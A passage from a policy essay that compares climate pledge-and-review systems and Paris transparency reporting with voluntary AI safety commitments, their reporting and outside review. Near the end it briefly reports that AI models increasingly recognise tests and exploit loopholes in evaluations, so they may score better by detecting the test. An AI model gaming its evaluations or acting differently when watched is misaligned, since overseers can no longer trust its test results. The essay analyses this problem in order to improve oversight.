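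AI companies don't compete for votes, but they could use a similar tactic. A company that cares little about its reputation could support a strict joint pledge, expecting it to restrict more conscientious rivals. A company's current leaders could also use a public pledge to bind their successors, as Green binds Brown.

### Who pledges too little

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, treats small pledges as a drawback accepted to get more countries to join. In negotiations like those for the Kyoto Protocol, each country's cuts depend on what the others offer, so its target reflects their interests as well as its own. Under pledge and review, a country gives the others' interests a smaller weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. Within a fixed group, lowering *w* makes every country pledge less and leaves them all worse off.

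However, small pledges make joining cheap. Harstad calculates that an agreement can hold about 1 + 2/*w* members before another would rather stay out. Each member's extra effort is proportional to *w* times the number of other members, and these two changes cancel out:

| Weight on others' interests (*w*) | Members | Extra effort per member | Total extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full negotiation) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
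| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 |

If countries are free to stay out, pledge and review can produce more in total even though each country gives less weight to the others. The advantage disappears if the same countries would join either way. Harstad estimates that the most committed countries would prefer the Paris procedure only if 28 or fewer of them would take part regardless. Kyoto set binding targets for 37 countries. The estimate is illustrative because Harstad chose the weight for Paris to match its membership of about 195.

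For AI, the number of possible members is small. Suppose only six developers matter. In Harstad's model, a member's gain is proportional to (*n* − 1)² × *w*(1 − *w*/2), where *n* is the number of members. If all six would accept a fully negotiated deal, each would gain 12.5, compared with 8 under pledge and review with *w* at 0.4. If only three would accept the negotiated deal, each of them would gain 2. The case for loose pledges therefore depends on whether the leading developers would refuse something stricter. The White House accord of September 2026 drew far fewer companies than the Seoul commitments, but its signatories included most of the leading American developers, so having few signatories may be less of a loss for AI than for the climate.

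Harstad's main results assume that parties keep their pledges, an assumption Melnick and Smith do not make. The two models are compatible, since a government may pledge little because it ignores others' interests, or pledge a lot because it expects someone else to pay.

### Who could shame an AI company?

Journalists, researchers, legislators and rival companies can accuse an AI company of breaking its word. But when British parliamentarians accused Google of this over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company had published the missing model card four months earlier, so their letter could only affect how it handled later models. Eight Seoul signatories still had no safety framework ten months after the deadline, so any embarrassment they had suffered by then was evidently not enough to make them produce one.

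Shaming also works only if outsiders notice the breach. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for instance, but outsiders could not tell which of them were careless. As in the common-pot game, the less likely anyone is to notice a breach, the more it must hurt to be exposed.

Estimates of how much customers, staff and investors would punish a broken safety pledge are largely conjecture. Business customers have good reason to care whether a model leaks their data or makes costly mistakes. They have less reason to pay extra for precautions against a biological attack, because those protect everyone, including other companies' customers. Investors may worry about lawsuits and regulation, but they may also lose money if a company delays a profitable model to keep its pledge.

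Staff probably have the most power, since leading developers depend on researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Employees can impose a large enough penalty to change a company's decision, though in this case they were defending its leader rather than a safety promise.

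### Catalytic cooperation

The mechanisms so far take each party's costs and preferences as given. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, argues that in climate policy early action changes both. His argument needs three conditions:

1. Acting brings private benefits as well as public ones. Replacing coal, for example, also cleans the local air.
2. Parties differ, so that some of them gain from acting even when nobody else does.
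3. Action by some makes later action cheaper or more attractive for others.

Suppose players now also get a private benefit from each unit they put in the common pot, and each player who contributes everything lowers the next player's cost by 0.2 per unit.

| Player | Private benefit per unit | Total return per unit, with 0.4 from the pot | Cost per unit when their turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
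| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All five contribute, without any penalty. But if B's private benefit falls to 0.3, B's return of 0.7 no longer covers the cost of 0.8, and only A contributes. Hale's mechanism therefore needs willing first movers and no large gaps in willingness among those who follow. Having more participants helps, which is one reason he welcomes cities and companies into the climate regime.

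Wind power is Hale's main example. California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies for it between 1970 and 2000, and its cost fell by 85%. Later, places with less interest in the environment, such as Texas, installed turbines in large numbers. That spending came before the Paris pledges, so the example is better evidence that early investment lowers costs than that pledges change behavior. Hale argues that flexible pledges let willing countries start early, and that renewing the pledges every five years captures what other countries have since become willing to do.

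Parties can also learn from each other's plans. China drew on foreign expertise when it designed its emissions trading system, after the European Commission had struggled with its own. This works only if plans are detailed enough to copy and someone finds out which ones succeeded. New industries also create political support, because companies that make or use clean technology want the policies behind it to continue. But these companies need somewhere to grow before they can outweigh the established industries that oppose them.

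Hale disagrees with Barrett and Dannenberg about how much free riders matter. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, one or two free riders usually ruined the result. Hale expects them to do less damage when parties act for their own reasons, and points out that every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement. But he accepts that catalytic cooperation won't reach everyone. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration*, he expects established industries, and the countries that depend on them, to fight changes that the treaty cannot force on them.

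AI safety partly meets Hale's conditions. Companies can learn from the twelve safety frameworks that METR listed, and a developer that publishes a good test for dangerous capabilities saves others the work of inventing it. They can share less about security because it requires secrecy. The September accord could also create new supporters. If it gives outside auditors steady work, they will have a financial interest in keeping audits and extending them to more companies. But auditors are unlikely to become a strong counterweight because they depend on fees from the developers they assess, whereas solar and wind companies grew by replacing fossil fuels.

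One company's safety spending can lower costs for others, depending on what it buys. Published research and testing software can work like wind turbines, which became cheaper for everyone as early buyers paid for improvements. Guarding model weights or holding back a model for more testing is closer to another of Hale's examples, refugee resettlement, where one country taking people in doesn't make it cheaper for the next to do so. Each company has to bear those costs itself, and a delay may cost it more if its rivals are moving quickly.

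## Has the Paris cycle raised ambition?

Governments have made three rounds of pledges under the Paris Agreement. The second, which most of them submitted around the Glasgow COP of 2021, was clearly stronger than the first. The third, due in 2025, was the first to follow a global stocktake and so the first full test of the ratchet. Many governments submitted late, and the new pledges barely changed the outlook for global warming.

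### How the ratchet should work

Under Article 3 of the Paris Agreement (text on the UNFCCC website), the efforts of all parties "will represent a progression over time", which covers adaptation and finance as well as emission targets. A stocktake takes place two years before each round of pledges (2023 for the 2025 round, 2028 for the 2030 round), so governments know how far they are falling short before they write new plans.

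The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. In the closing decision, UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), governments noted that their existing pledges would cut emissions by only 2% between 2019 and 2030. The cut would reach 5.3% if developing countries also met their conditional targets, which depend on outside money and technology. Keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot required cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035.

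After acknowledging such a large shortfall, governments asked little of each other. They requested that countries revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2024, and encouraged them to set economy-wide targets in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C in the next round of pledges. Both provisions allow for "different national circumstances", and the second begins by reaffirming that each country determines its own pledge.

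### Why no government has to pledge more

Under the treaty, each new pledge is expected to be a progression beyond the last, but the treaty never defines progression. Barbados's new pledge shows why a definition would help. It keeps a target of cutting emissions to 70% below business as usual in 2030 and adds a target of 45% below 2008 levels in 2035. The UN Development Programme's *A Decade of the Paris Agreement* (2026) presents this as a more ambitious plan, and it may well be. But business as usual is a forecast of emissions without new measures, so an outsider who doesn't know the forecast can't tell which target is stricter.

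Neither the expert reviews nor the stocktake judges individual pledges, so no reviewer can settle whether the Paris cycle has raised ambition. Raiser and colleagues point out that the compliance committee mostly checks procedure, such as whether a pledge arrived on time with the right information. They also found no fitting analogy for the ratchet in the other treaty systems they studied, so there is little past experience to suggest that a ratchet will work.

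In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that countries don't have complete discretion over what they pledge. They must do their utmost to make each pledge reflect their highest possible ambition, by a standard that depends partly on their contribution to past emissions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). Pledges must also become "more demanding over time" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). The United States and Kuwait had argued that the content of pledges was not open to review, but the judges were unanimous, according to Just Security.

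Campaigners can use the opinion in national courts. But it is advisory, and a government that submits a weak pledge still faces no penalty under the treaty.

### Late pledges and an American exit

Most governments missed the original February 2025 deadline for their pledges. By 30 September, only 60 parties had submitted or announced one, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*. Then 53 parties submitted pledges in November, the month of the COP in Belém, Brazil. UNDP counted 128 by the end of the year, with India and Argentina the only G20 members yet to submit. More than 50 countries had postponed their pledges to 2026.

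By 18 November 2026, 167 countries had submitted new pledges, according to a draft decision from COP31, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). That left roughly 27 countries without one 21 months after the original deadline. The rush before Belém suggests that governments respond more to a meeting where others will notice a missing pledge than to a deadline.

The United States submitted a pledge in December 2024, when President Biden had a month left in office. In January 2025 President Trump began withdrawing the country from the Paris Agreement for the second time, and the exit took effect a year later. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. The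 UN Environment Programme rounds the effect to 0.1°C. Neither figure includes any effect on what other countries are willing to do.

In Melnick and Smith's model, a party can use an expensive pledge to bind its successor, but in this case the successor left the Paris Agreement after giving a year's notice.

### What the pledges add up to

UNEP compares national pledges with the treaty's goals every autumn. In its October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), it puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases to a common scale. Applying UNEP's percentages to that total gives the following picture for 2035:

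| | Cut from 2025 level | Emissions in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 11–15% | 50–52 |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | 24% | 44 |
| Lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C | 45% | 32 |

The pledges would therefore deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut that the 1.5°C path requires. UNEP estimates the ambition gap at 16 billion tonnes, counting conditional pledges, which is slightly less than these rounded percentages imply.

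This year UNEP changed the path it measures pledges against, because the old one, on which warming barely exceeded 1.5°C, is now out of reach. On the new path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The gap would have been larger against the old path, at 25 billion tonnes, so much of the apparent narrowing comes from accepting more warming. The new path also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century.

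A week after UNEP's report, the UN climate secretariat published an estimate that looks bleaker, mainly because it measures cuts from 2019 and compares them with the old path. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Muser Press, 2026) reports the secretariat's finding that pledges from 154 countries would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% with conditional targets, against a required 60%. Emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year over the past decade. At that rate, cuts of 6–9% from the 2019 level equal roughly 10–13% from the 2025 level, which is close to UNEP's range.

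Estimates of warming by 2100 show what has changed since the Paris Agreement. The first row combines the UN climate secretariat's estimate for the original pledges with a pre-Paris projection that governments cited in the stocktake.

| Estimate | If governments keep their pledges | On current policies |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | 2.7°C | About 4°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
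| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

These estimates rest on different models and different assumptions about what happens after the pledges expire, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, expected warming on pledges is about where it was in 2015, while expected warming on current policies has fallen by more than a degree, so policies have largely caught up with the pledges.

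In the COP31 draft, governments would acknowledge that the Paris Agreement "is working" because expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C. This comparison is flattering because the first figure is a forecast from before the treaty, while the second assumes that every government keeps its pledges. If both forecasts are based on the policies in place at the time, expected warming has fallen from about 4°C to 2.8°C, which is still a large drop.

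The latest round of pledges contributed very little of this. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put projected warming under the pledges about 0.3°C lower than a year earlier. Revised methods accounted for 0.1°C of that, and UNEP expected the American exit to cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves about 0.1°C for the new pledges. By October 2026 the estimate had risen again to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The American exit can explain only part of the rise.

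Climate Action Tracker says climate action has stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out. It still projects 2.6°C of warming under 2030 and 2035 targets. Adding long-term targets such as net zero by 2050 lowers the projection to 2.1°C, which is 0.1°C lower than last year. The only recent improvement therefore depends on promises that today's leaders will mostly not have to carry out.

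### Comparing the three rounds

The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* offers the most direct test of the ratchet. It calculates how fast energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would change each year under each round of pledges.

| Pledges | Yearly change in emissions |
|---|---|
| None (actual trend since 2010) | +1.1% |
| First round, to 2030 | +0.6% |
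| Revised round at Glasgow, to 2030 | about −1% |
| New round, to 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% with conditional targets |

By this measure, ambition rose once and then fell back. Over eleven years, emissions end up more than 4% higher if they rise 0.4% a year, and about 10% lower if they fall 1% a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the new round, because the IEA excludes the United States from it and some countries had not yet submitted pledges. The rates also cover only energy, so they don't match UNEP's totals for all greenhouse gases.

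Advanced economies' new pledges are much stronger than the average. They imply emissions cuts of 5.5% a year, and 38 of the 41 advanced economies with a net-zero target now promise to cut emissions fast enough to meet it. Developing economies' pledges imply emissions growth of 2.6% a year, barely below the 2.7% implied by the previous round. Business Today (2025) reports that some countries' new pledges were weaker than their existing policies, so those countries could meet them without further effort.

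UNDP is more optimistic, concluding that the ratchet "is working" but too slowly. It bases this on improvements in the plans. More than three-quarters of countries set an economy-wide target for 2035, 89% expanded their policies in particular sectors, and 38% covered additional gases. These improvements are real and should make the next round easier to check. But a country can cover more gases without promising to emit less, so the IEA's comparison is better evidence about ambition. UNDP also has a stake in the answer, since UN agencies helped 61 of the countries prepare their pledges.

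### How much credit does the cycle deserve?

The timing is consistent with the Paris Agreement having raised ambition. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Before the treaty, forecasters expected emissions in 2035 to be 20–48% above the 2019 level. At the end of 2025, UNDP projected that they would be about 12% below it if countries kept their pledges. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projections and encouraging renewable energy and climate policies, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). One plausible mechanism is that preparing pledges stimulated policymaking at home, as Höhne and others found in research cited by Raiser and colleagues.

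But solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. If forecasters underestimated the effect of cheap solar panels, their projection of 4°C was too high regardless of diplomacy, and some of the progress since then is a correction to the forecast. In the stocktake decision, governments attributed the falling cost of solar, wind and energy storage to better technology, larger scale and more efficient manufacturing. Clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, and India was installing renewables at a record pace even though it had not submitted its new pledge by the end of that year.

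The best evidence of cause and effect is for domestic policies. UNEP examined more than 220 evaluations of climate policies for its 2026 report. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that policies aimed at electricity cut the sector's emissions by an average of 9% compared with an estimate of what would have happened without them. Governments may have adopted some of these policies to meet their pledges, so the finding doesn't count against the pledge cycle. But there is no comparable estimate for the pledge cycle itself, because almost every country joined at once, leaving no similar group of countries outside it for comparison.

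These causes also reinforce each other. A pledge can lead to a subsidy, the subsidy to cheaper turbines, and cheaper turbines to a more ambitious pledge, much as Hale's theory predicts. It is therefore probably impossible to measure exactly how much each cause contributed.

One rough check is whether policies improved after the strongest round of pledges, made in Glasgow in 2021. Climate Action Tracker projected 2.7°C of warming under current policies that year, and it projects the same now. UNEP's estimate fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, though partly because its methods changed. Policies might have got worse without the Glasgow pledges, given the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Still, five years without improvement in Climate Action Tracker's projection are hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger pledges reliably lead to stronger policies.

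Most of the cycle's benefit probably came early, from getting nearly every government to adopt a target at all. There is much less evidence that repeating the cycle raises ambition, and the third round is evidence against this.

### What a ratchet for AI would need

The first requirement is a baseline, a record of what each company was doing when it made its pledge. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments could serve as a crude baseline if someone repeated the count with the same indicators. An AI baseline also goes out of date in a way that an emissions baseline doesn't. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm in 2035 as in 2025, but a set of safety tests that was adequate for the models of 2024 may miss dangerous abilities in those of 2027. A company that renews the same promise every year is therefore promising less protection each time.

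The second is a rule for calling one pledge stronger than another. AI pledges have no common unit like tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a simple rule would count a new pledge as stronger if it improves at least one promise and weakens none. By that rule, the White House accord of September 2026 strengthens the pledges of Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which added an outside auditor to commitments they had made in 2023. But the rule can't rank a new pledge if the company publishes its test results sooner and also raises the level of risk it will accept. Such cases would come up often, since some companies have already loosened parts of their safety frameworks.

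A collective goal is the hardest of the three to supply. The easiest kind to measure is a coverage goal, such as having every frontier developer publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR's list included twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, leaving a gap of eight companies. That gap is worth closing, but coverage is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. A goal for limiting the danger itself, comparable to 2°C, would need a measure of risk that companies and governments both accept, and they don't have one.

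A ratchet currently has little to act on because the summit pledges don't form a sequence. A company could do everything it promised in New Delhi without getting any closer to keeping its Seoul promise on severe risks. The White House texts of 2023 and 2026 are closer to a series because both deal with outside scrutiny of safety, but the number of signatories fell from sixteen to six.

The Geneva summit in June 2027 could start a real sequence of pledges by returning to the commitments companies made in Seoul. The Swiss could ask the same twenty companies for updated frameworks and have each list what it has tightened or loosened since its last version. The eight without a framework would submit their first, more than two years late.

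## Could the Paris reporting rules work for AI commitments?

Outsiders need regular reports on a company's actions to judge whether it has kept a pledge and whether its next one is stronger. Under the Paris Agreement's enhanced transparency framework, each party should submit a biennial transparency report. AI companies could copy most of the procedure for writing and reviewing these reports, but the content would be harder to copy because AI has no agreed measure of risk.

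### What countries report

Governments adopted the detailed rules in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). A country starts with an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, which must cover energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste, and report seven gases for every year since 1990. The latest figures can be at most two years old. Each gas is weighted by how much it warms the planet over 100 years, so a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a country changes a method, it must also recalculate the earlier years, because a change in accounting could otherwise look like a fall in emissions.

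A country that has no figure for a cell in the inventory tables must enter a code giving the reason, such as that the activity does not occur there, that the country has not estimated the emissions, or that the figure is confidential. It can skip a source as too small to matter only if that source produces less than 0.05% of national emissions.

The country then reports progress towards its pledge, using indicators it chooses. These can be numbers, such as total emissions or hectares of new forest, or descriptions of how a policy is going. For each one, the country gives a starting value, the latest value and the method, in a table with a common format. A country that pledged to cut emissions by 40% by 2030 would probably choose total emissions. Once it has data for 2030, it must state whether it met the target.

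Developing countries with limited capacity can follow easier rules, such as reporting three gases instead of seven and using figures that are three years old. Each country decides whether it needs this flexibility, but it has to explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when that will improve. According to UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts* (2026), Guinea-Bissau reported three gases because its data were limited, and held weekly meetings to resolve problems with the figures. The least developed countries and small island states can decide whether to report at all.

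### What reviewers may not judge

The UN climate secretariat picks a review team from a list of experts, most of them nominated by governments. The team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the same team can't review a country twice in a row. The experts send the government questions and spend a week on the review, sometimes in the country. They then give the government a draft report to comment on. They issue a "recommendation" where the country has broken a mandatory rule and an "encouragement" where it has fallen short of an optional one. The secretariat publishes the final report.

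The reviewers may not make political judgments or assess whether a country's pledge is adequate, whether its indicators are suitable, whether its domestic policies go far enough, or whether it needs the flexibility it claimed. A country could therefore promise very little, report on it accurately and receive a clean review.

The lead reviewers agreed in May 2026 that reviewers should not decide whether the conditions attached to a country's target, such as foreign funding, were met (UNFCCC, *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2026). The country decides, and if it says they were not met, reviewers don't assess its progress towards the target unless it asks them to.

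After the expert review, other governments can submit written questions, and the country presents its report at a session that anyone can watch online. In June 2026, 37 countries, including China, took part in the largest of these sessions so far. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) counts 148 questions from 25 parties, about half of them on pledges and policies for cutting emissions. That is an average of four questions per country, which is light scrutiny, though large emitters may have received more.

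The last part of the system is the compliance committee. It opens a case when a country fails to submit a pledge or a required report, or doesn't take part in the question session. It can write to the government, meet its officials and help them find support, but it can't impose penalties. It can also take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reporting. In mid-2026 its members were still working out what should count as such an inconsistency, according to *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), an article from the American climate think tank C2ES.

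### Did the reports arrive?

The first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. Around 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) puts the total at 105 by late February 2025, with all the missing reports from developing countries. The total had reached 134 by the end of July 2026.

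Most countries that had to report eventually did. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) lists 105 parties that had submitted everything mandatory by July 2026 and 14 that had not, a compliance rate of 88%. Of the roughly 75 parties that could choose whether to report, only 27 had done so by early June.

The later stages are slower. By the end of July 2026, experts had carried out 86 reviews and 49 parties had taken part in the question session. Another 37 were due to do so in November, which would leave 108 that had not. Most countries will therefore reach the deadline for their second report, 31 December 2026, before other governments have questioned them about the first.

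The faults that reviewers found in the first reports included missing tables and conditional targets with no explanation of the conditions. Some countries had also made projections without using their most recent emissions data, which the lead reviewers decided the rules allow. These problems make reports harder to compare, but they are mostly faults of presentation, as one would expect when reviewers can't discuss whether a policy is good enough.

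The second round had barely begun by 20 May 2026, when UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed emissions inventories from 38 parties, mostly European, and no complete reports. At a workshop in Mozambique in April, participants said some African countries had started their second report before experts had finished reviewing the first, so they could not use all the feedback. Others were still waiting for the money they needed to start.

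The compliance committee opened 208 cases in 2025, most of them over late pledges, and about 59 were still pending in August 2026. C2ES credits the committee's supportive approach with much of the improvement, but the Belém COP in November 2025 also prompted a rush of pledges, and the two effects are hard to separate. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that twelve countries ignored repeated enquiries about their missing pledges. The committee then invited them to a meeting.

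### Does reporting change behaviour?

Raiser and colleagues found that review alone gives states little reason to change policy. They identify two main weaknesses in the Paris version. It bans judging whether pledges are adequate, and its secretariat may lack the resources for so many reviews. They suggest that campaigners and researchers could partly make up for these weaknesses by using the reports. They also cite a legal analysis by Mayer, who defends the easy rules because flexibility keeps nearly every country in the system, and the system's findings can then add to political or legal pressure elsewhere.

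Governments mostly describe a different benefit. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 parties said the reporting system had helped strengthen climate governance at home, for instance by getting ministries to coordinate and track progress on the national pledge. South Africa found that preparing answers for its question session also improved coordination. These are the governments' own accounts, and they don't show that emissions fell. Many governments also depend on foreign consultants and a handful of trained staff, so the gains could disappear when those people leave.

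The best-supported effect of Paris reporting is that governments learn more about their own countries. A leading AI developer would probably learn less from reporting, because it already has detailed records of its own tests. AI reporting would therefore have to work mainly by informing outsiders, and the evidence for that effect is weaker.

### The Hiroshima reports

The nearest AI equivalent comes from the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, its members drew up the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a voluntary framework for developers to report how they apply the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

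The questionnaire covers topics such as how an organisation identifies and manages risks, how it governs its AI work, how it marks AI-generated content and what safety research it does. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 sets of answers for the OECD. According to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2025), many respondents were developing more sophisticated ways to test for and reduce risks. But Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a more structured version that separates the companies that develop models from those that build applications or use them. OECD (2026) names more than 50 organisations that promised to complete it.

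At the end of November, the OECD's public list contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Cohere joined them in 2026. Google reported in the first round, and an unnamed American entry is probably its second report. Amazon and Mistral had promised in May to use the new form, but neither had a 2026 report on the list. Meta and xAI have never appeared on it. Much of the growth has come from smaller firms and from organisations such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported twice. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier AI development they cover.

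The larger difference from the Paris system is that nobody reviews the content of the reports. Under the rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organisation vouches for the truth of its own answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but it doesn't investigate whether either has happened. The framework also has no public question session.

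Adding a round of written questions would cost little. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their answers to the OECD's reporting questionnaire, so governments and researchers could send follow-up questions and the OECD could publish the replies. Expert review would cost more, and reviewers would need access to information that companies don't publish if they were to do more than check documents.

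### System cards and outside indexes

Much of the public information about the safety of frontier models comes from model cards, which some companies call system cards. Each company decides what to put in them, though some companies must now also publish safety reports by law. Under the Paris rules, a country that changes how it counts emissions must recalculate its earlier figures. No international rule requires a company to run new tests on its older models, so readers often can't tell whether a different result reflects a different model or a different test.

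Outside groups use this material to rank companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scores developers' disclosures out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and what happens once people start using a model. The fall partly reflects a harder test. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025, and they added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Still, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted reports for the index and the researchers had to write the other six themselves.

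Disclosure has since improved in one area. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a report on 13 developers by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies have been more willing to share evidence that people find their products useful than evidence of harm.

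Other rankings judge safety as well as openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it used a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. xAI has published a safety framework, so it would count as a success despite its failing grade if companies were judged only on whether they had published one.

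Indexes that rank AI companies assess whether each company is doing enough, which Paris reviewers are not allowed to do for countries. Climate Action Tracker does make that assessment for countries, but it can start from emissions figures in a common unit. The AI rankings have to compare different documents about different tests, so their grades depend much more on judgment.

### A progress table for one Seoul commitment

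In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and keep their models below them. The table shows progress on that promise in the Paris format, with three possible indicators. Under Paris rules each company would fill in its own table, but this one combines the companies because the best public figure covers all twenty signatories.

| Indicator | Baseline, May 2024 | Latest value | Method | Reviewer |
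|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories with a published safety framework | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 (December 2025) | Count the published documents | METR, unofficially |
| Share of new frontier models with safety test results published by release day | Not compiled | Not compiled | Compare release dates with system card dates | None |
| Share of frontier models that stayed below their company's risk thresholds | Unknown | Companies' own statements only | Differs by company | None yet; six companies have agreed to hire auditors |

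Only the first row is complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the baseline is three. Anyone could update the latest value in an afternoon. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

A researcher could fill in the second row within a few weeks, since releases and system cards both have public dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as a miss because its card was late. The main difficulty would be agreeing on which models are at the frontier and what counts as a release.

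The third row is closest to what companies promised and the hardest to fill in. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether a model has passed. The auditors that the White House accord requires could eventually check some of this, though possibly only in private.

Even so, the Paris codes for missing figures would show why a cell is empty. For instance, the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights would have had to enter "not applicable", "not estimated" or "confidential".

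Reviewers working under Paris rules could check a company's counts and dates and ask it to explain its method, but they could not tell it that its threshold was too high. This is a bigger problem for AI than for the climate, where outsiders can judge for themselves whether a country's target in tonnes is weak. An AI version of the rules should therefore let reviewers assess the thresholds.

### Risk units, trade secrets and dangerous details

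Under the Paris rules, governments can add methane emissions to carbon dioxide emissions because they agreed on a rate for converting one to the other. No such rate exists between the risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon and the risk that it helps someone attack a power grid. Nobody can therefore add up the companies' reports, but companies could still report, since the Paris rules accept qualitative indicators.

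Measuring a single risk over time is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore score better because it recognised the test. The Paris rule on recalculation suggests a partial remedy. When a company adopts a better test, it should also run that test on its previous model and publish both results. This would show whether the model or the test had changed, but not if both models recognised the test.

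*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy and poorly against systems that game their evaluations. One example of trade secrecy is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but an expert who saw it could understand it. With frontier models, Rost argues, even full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone.

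Trade secrets are the easiest of these obstacles to deal with, because the Paris rules already offer a workable solution. Countries can combine figures to protect business and military information, and can show reviewers confidential material on the condition that they don't publish it. AI companies could do the same with their test methods and security measures. The Seoul commitments already let companies withhold sensitive information, but don't provide for a reviewer to see what they withheld and judge whether they had a good reason.

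Some safety information is also dangerous in itself. Detailed test results could show an attacker which model is most helpful for making a weapon, or which safeguards fail. Confidential review would help here as well, but Paris review teams include foreign experts, which would not suit this material. A Chinese expert learns little of military value from reviewing Germany's emissions, but could learn a great deal from an American company's unpublished tests of a model's hacking ability. Governments would probably insist that their own institutes review the most sensitive material and share only the conclusions. Other countries would then have to trust reviewers they did not choose, without seeing the evidence.

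## How far have companies kept their net-zero pledges?

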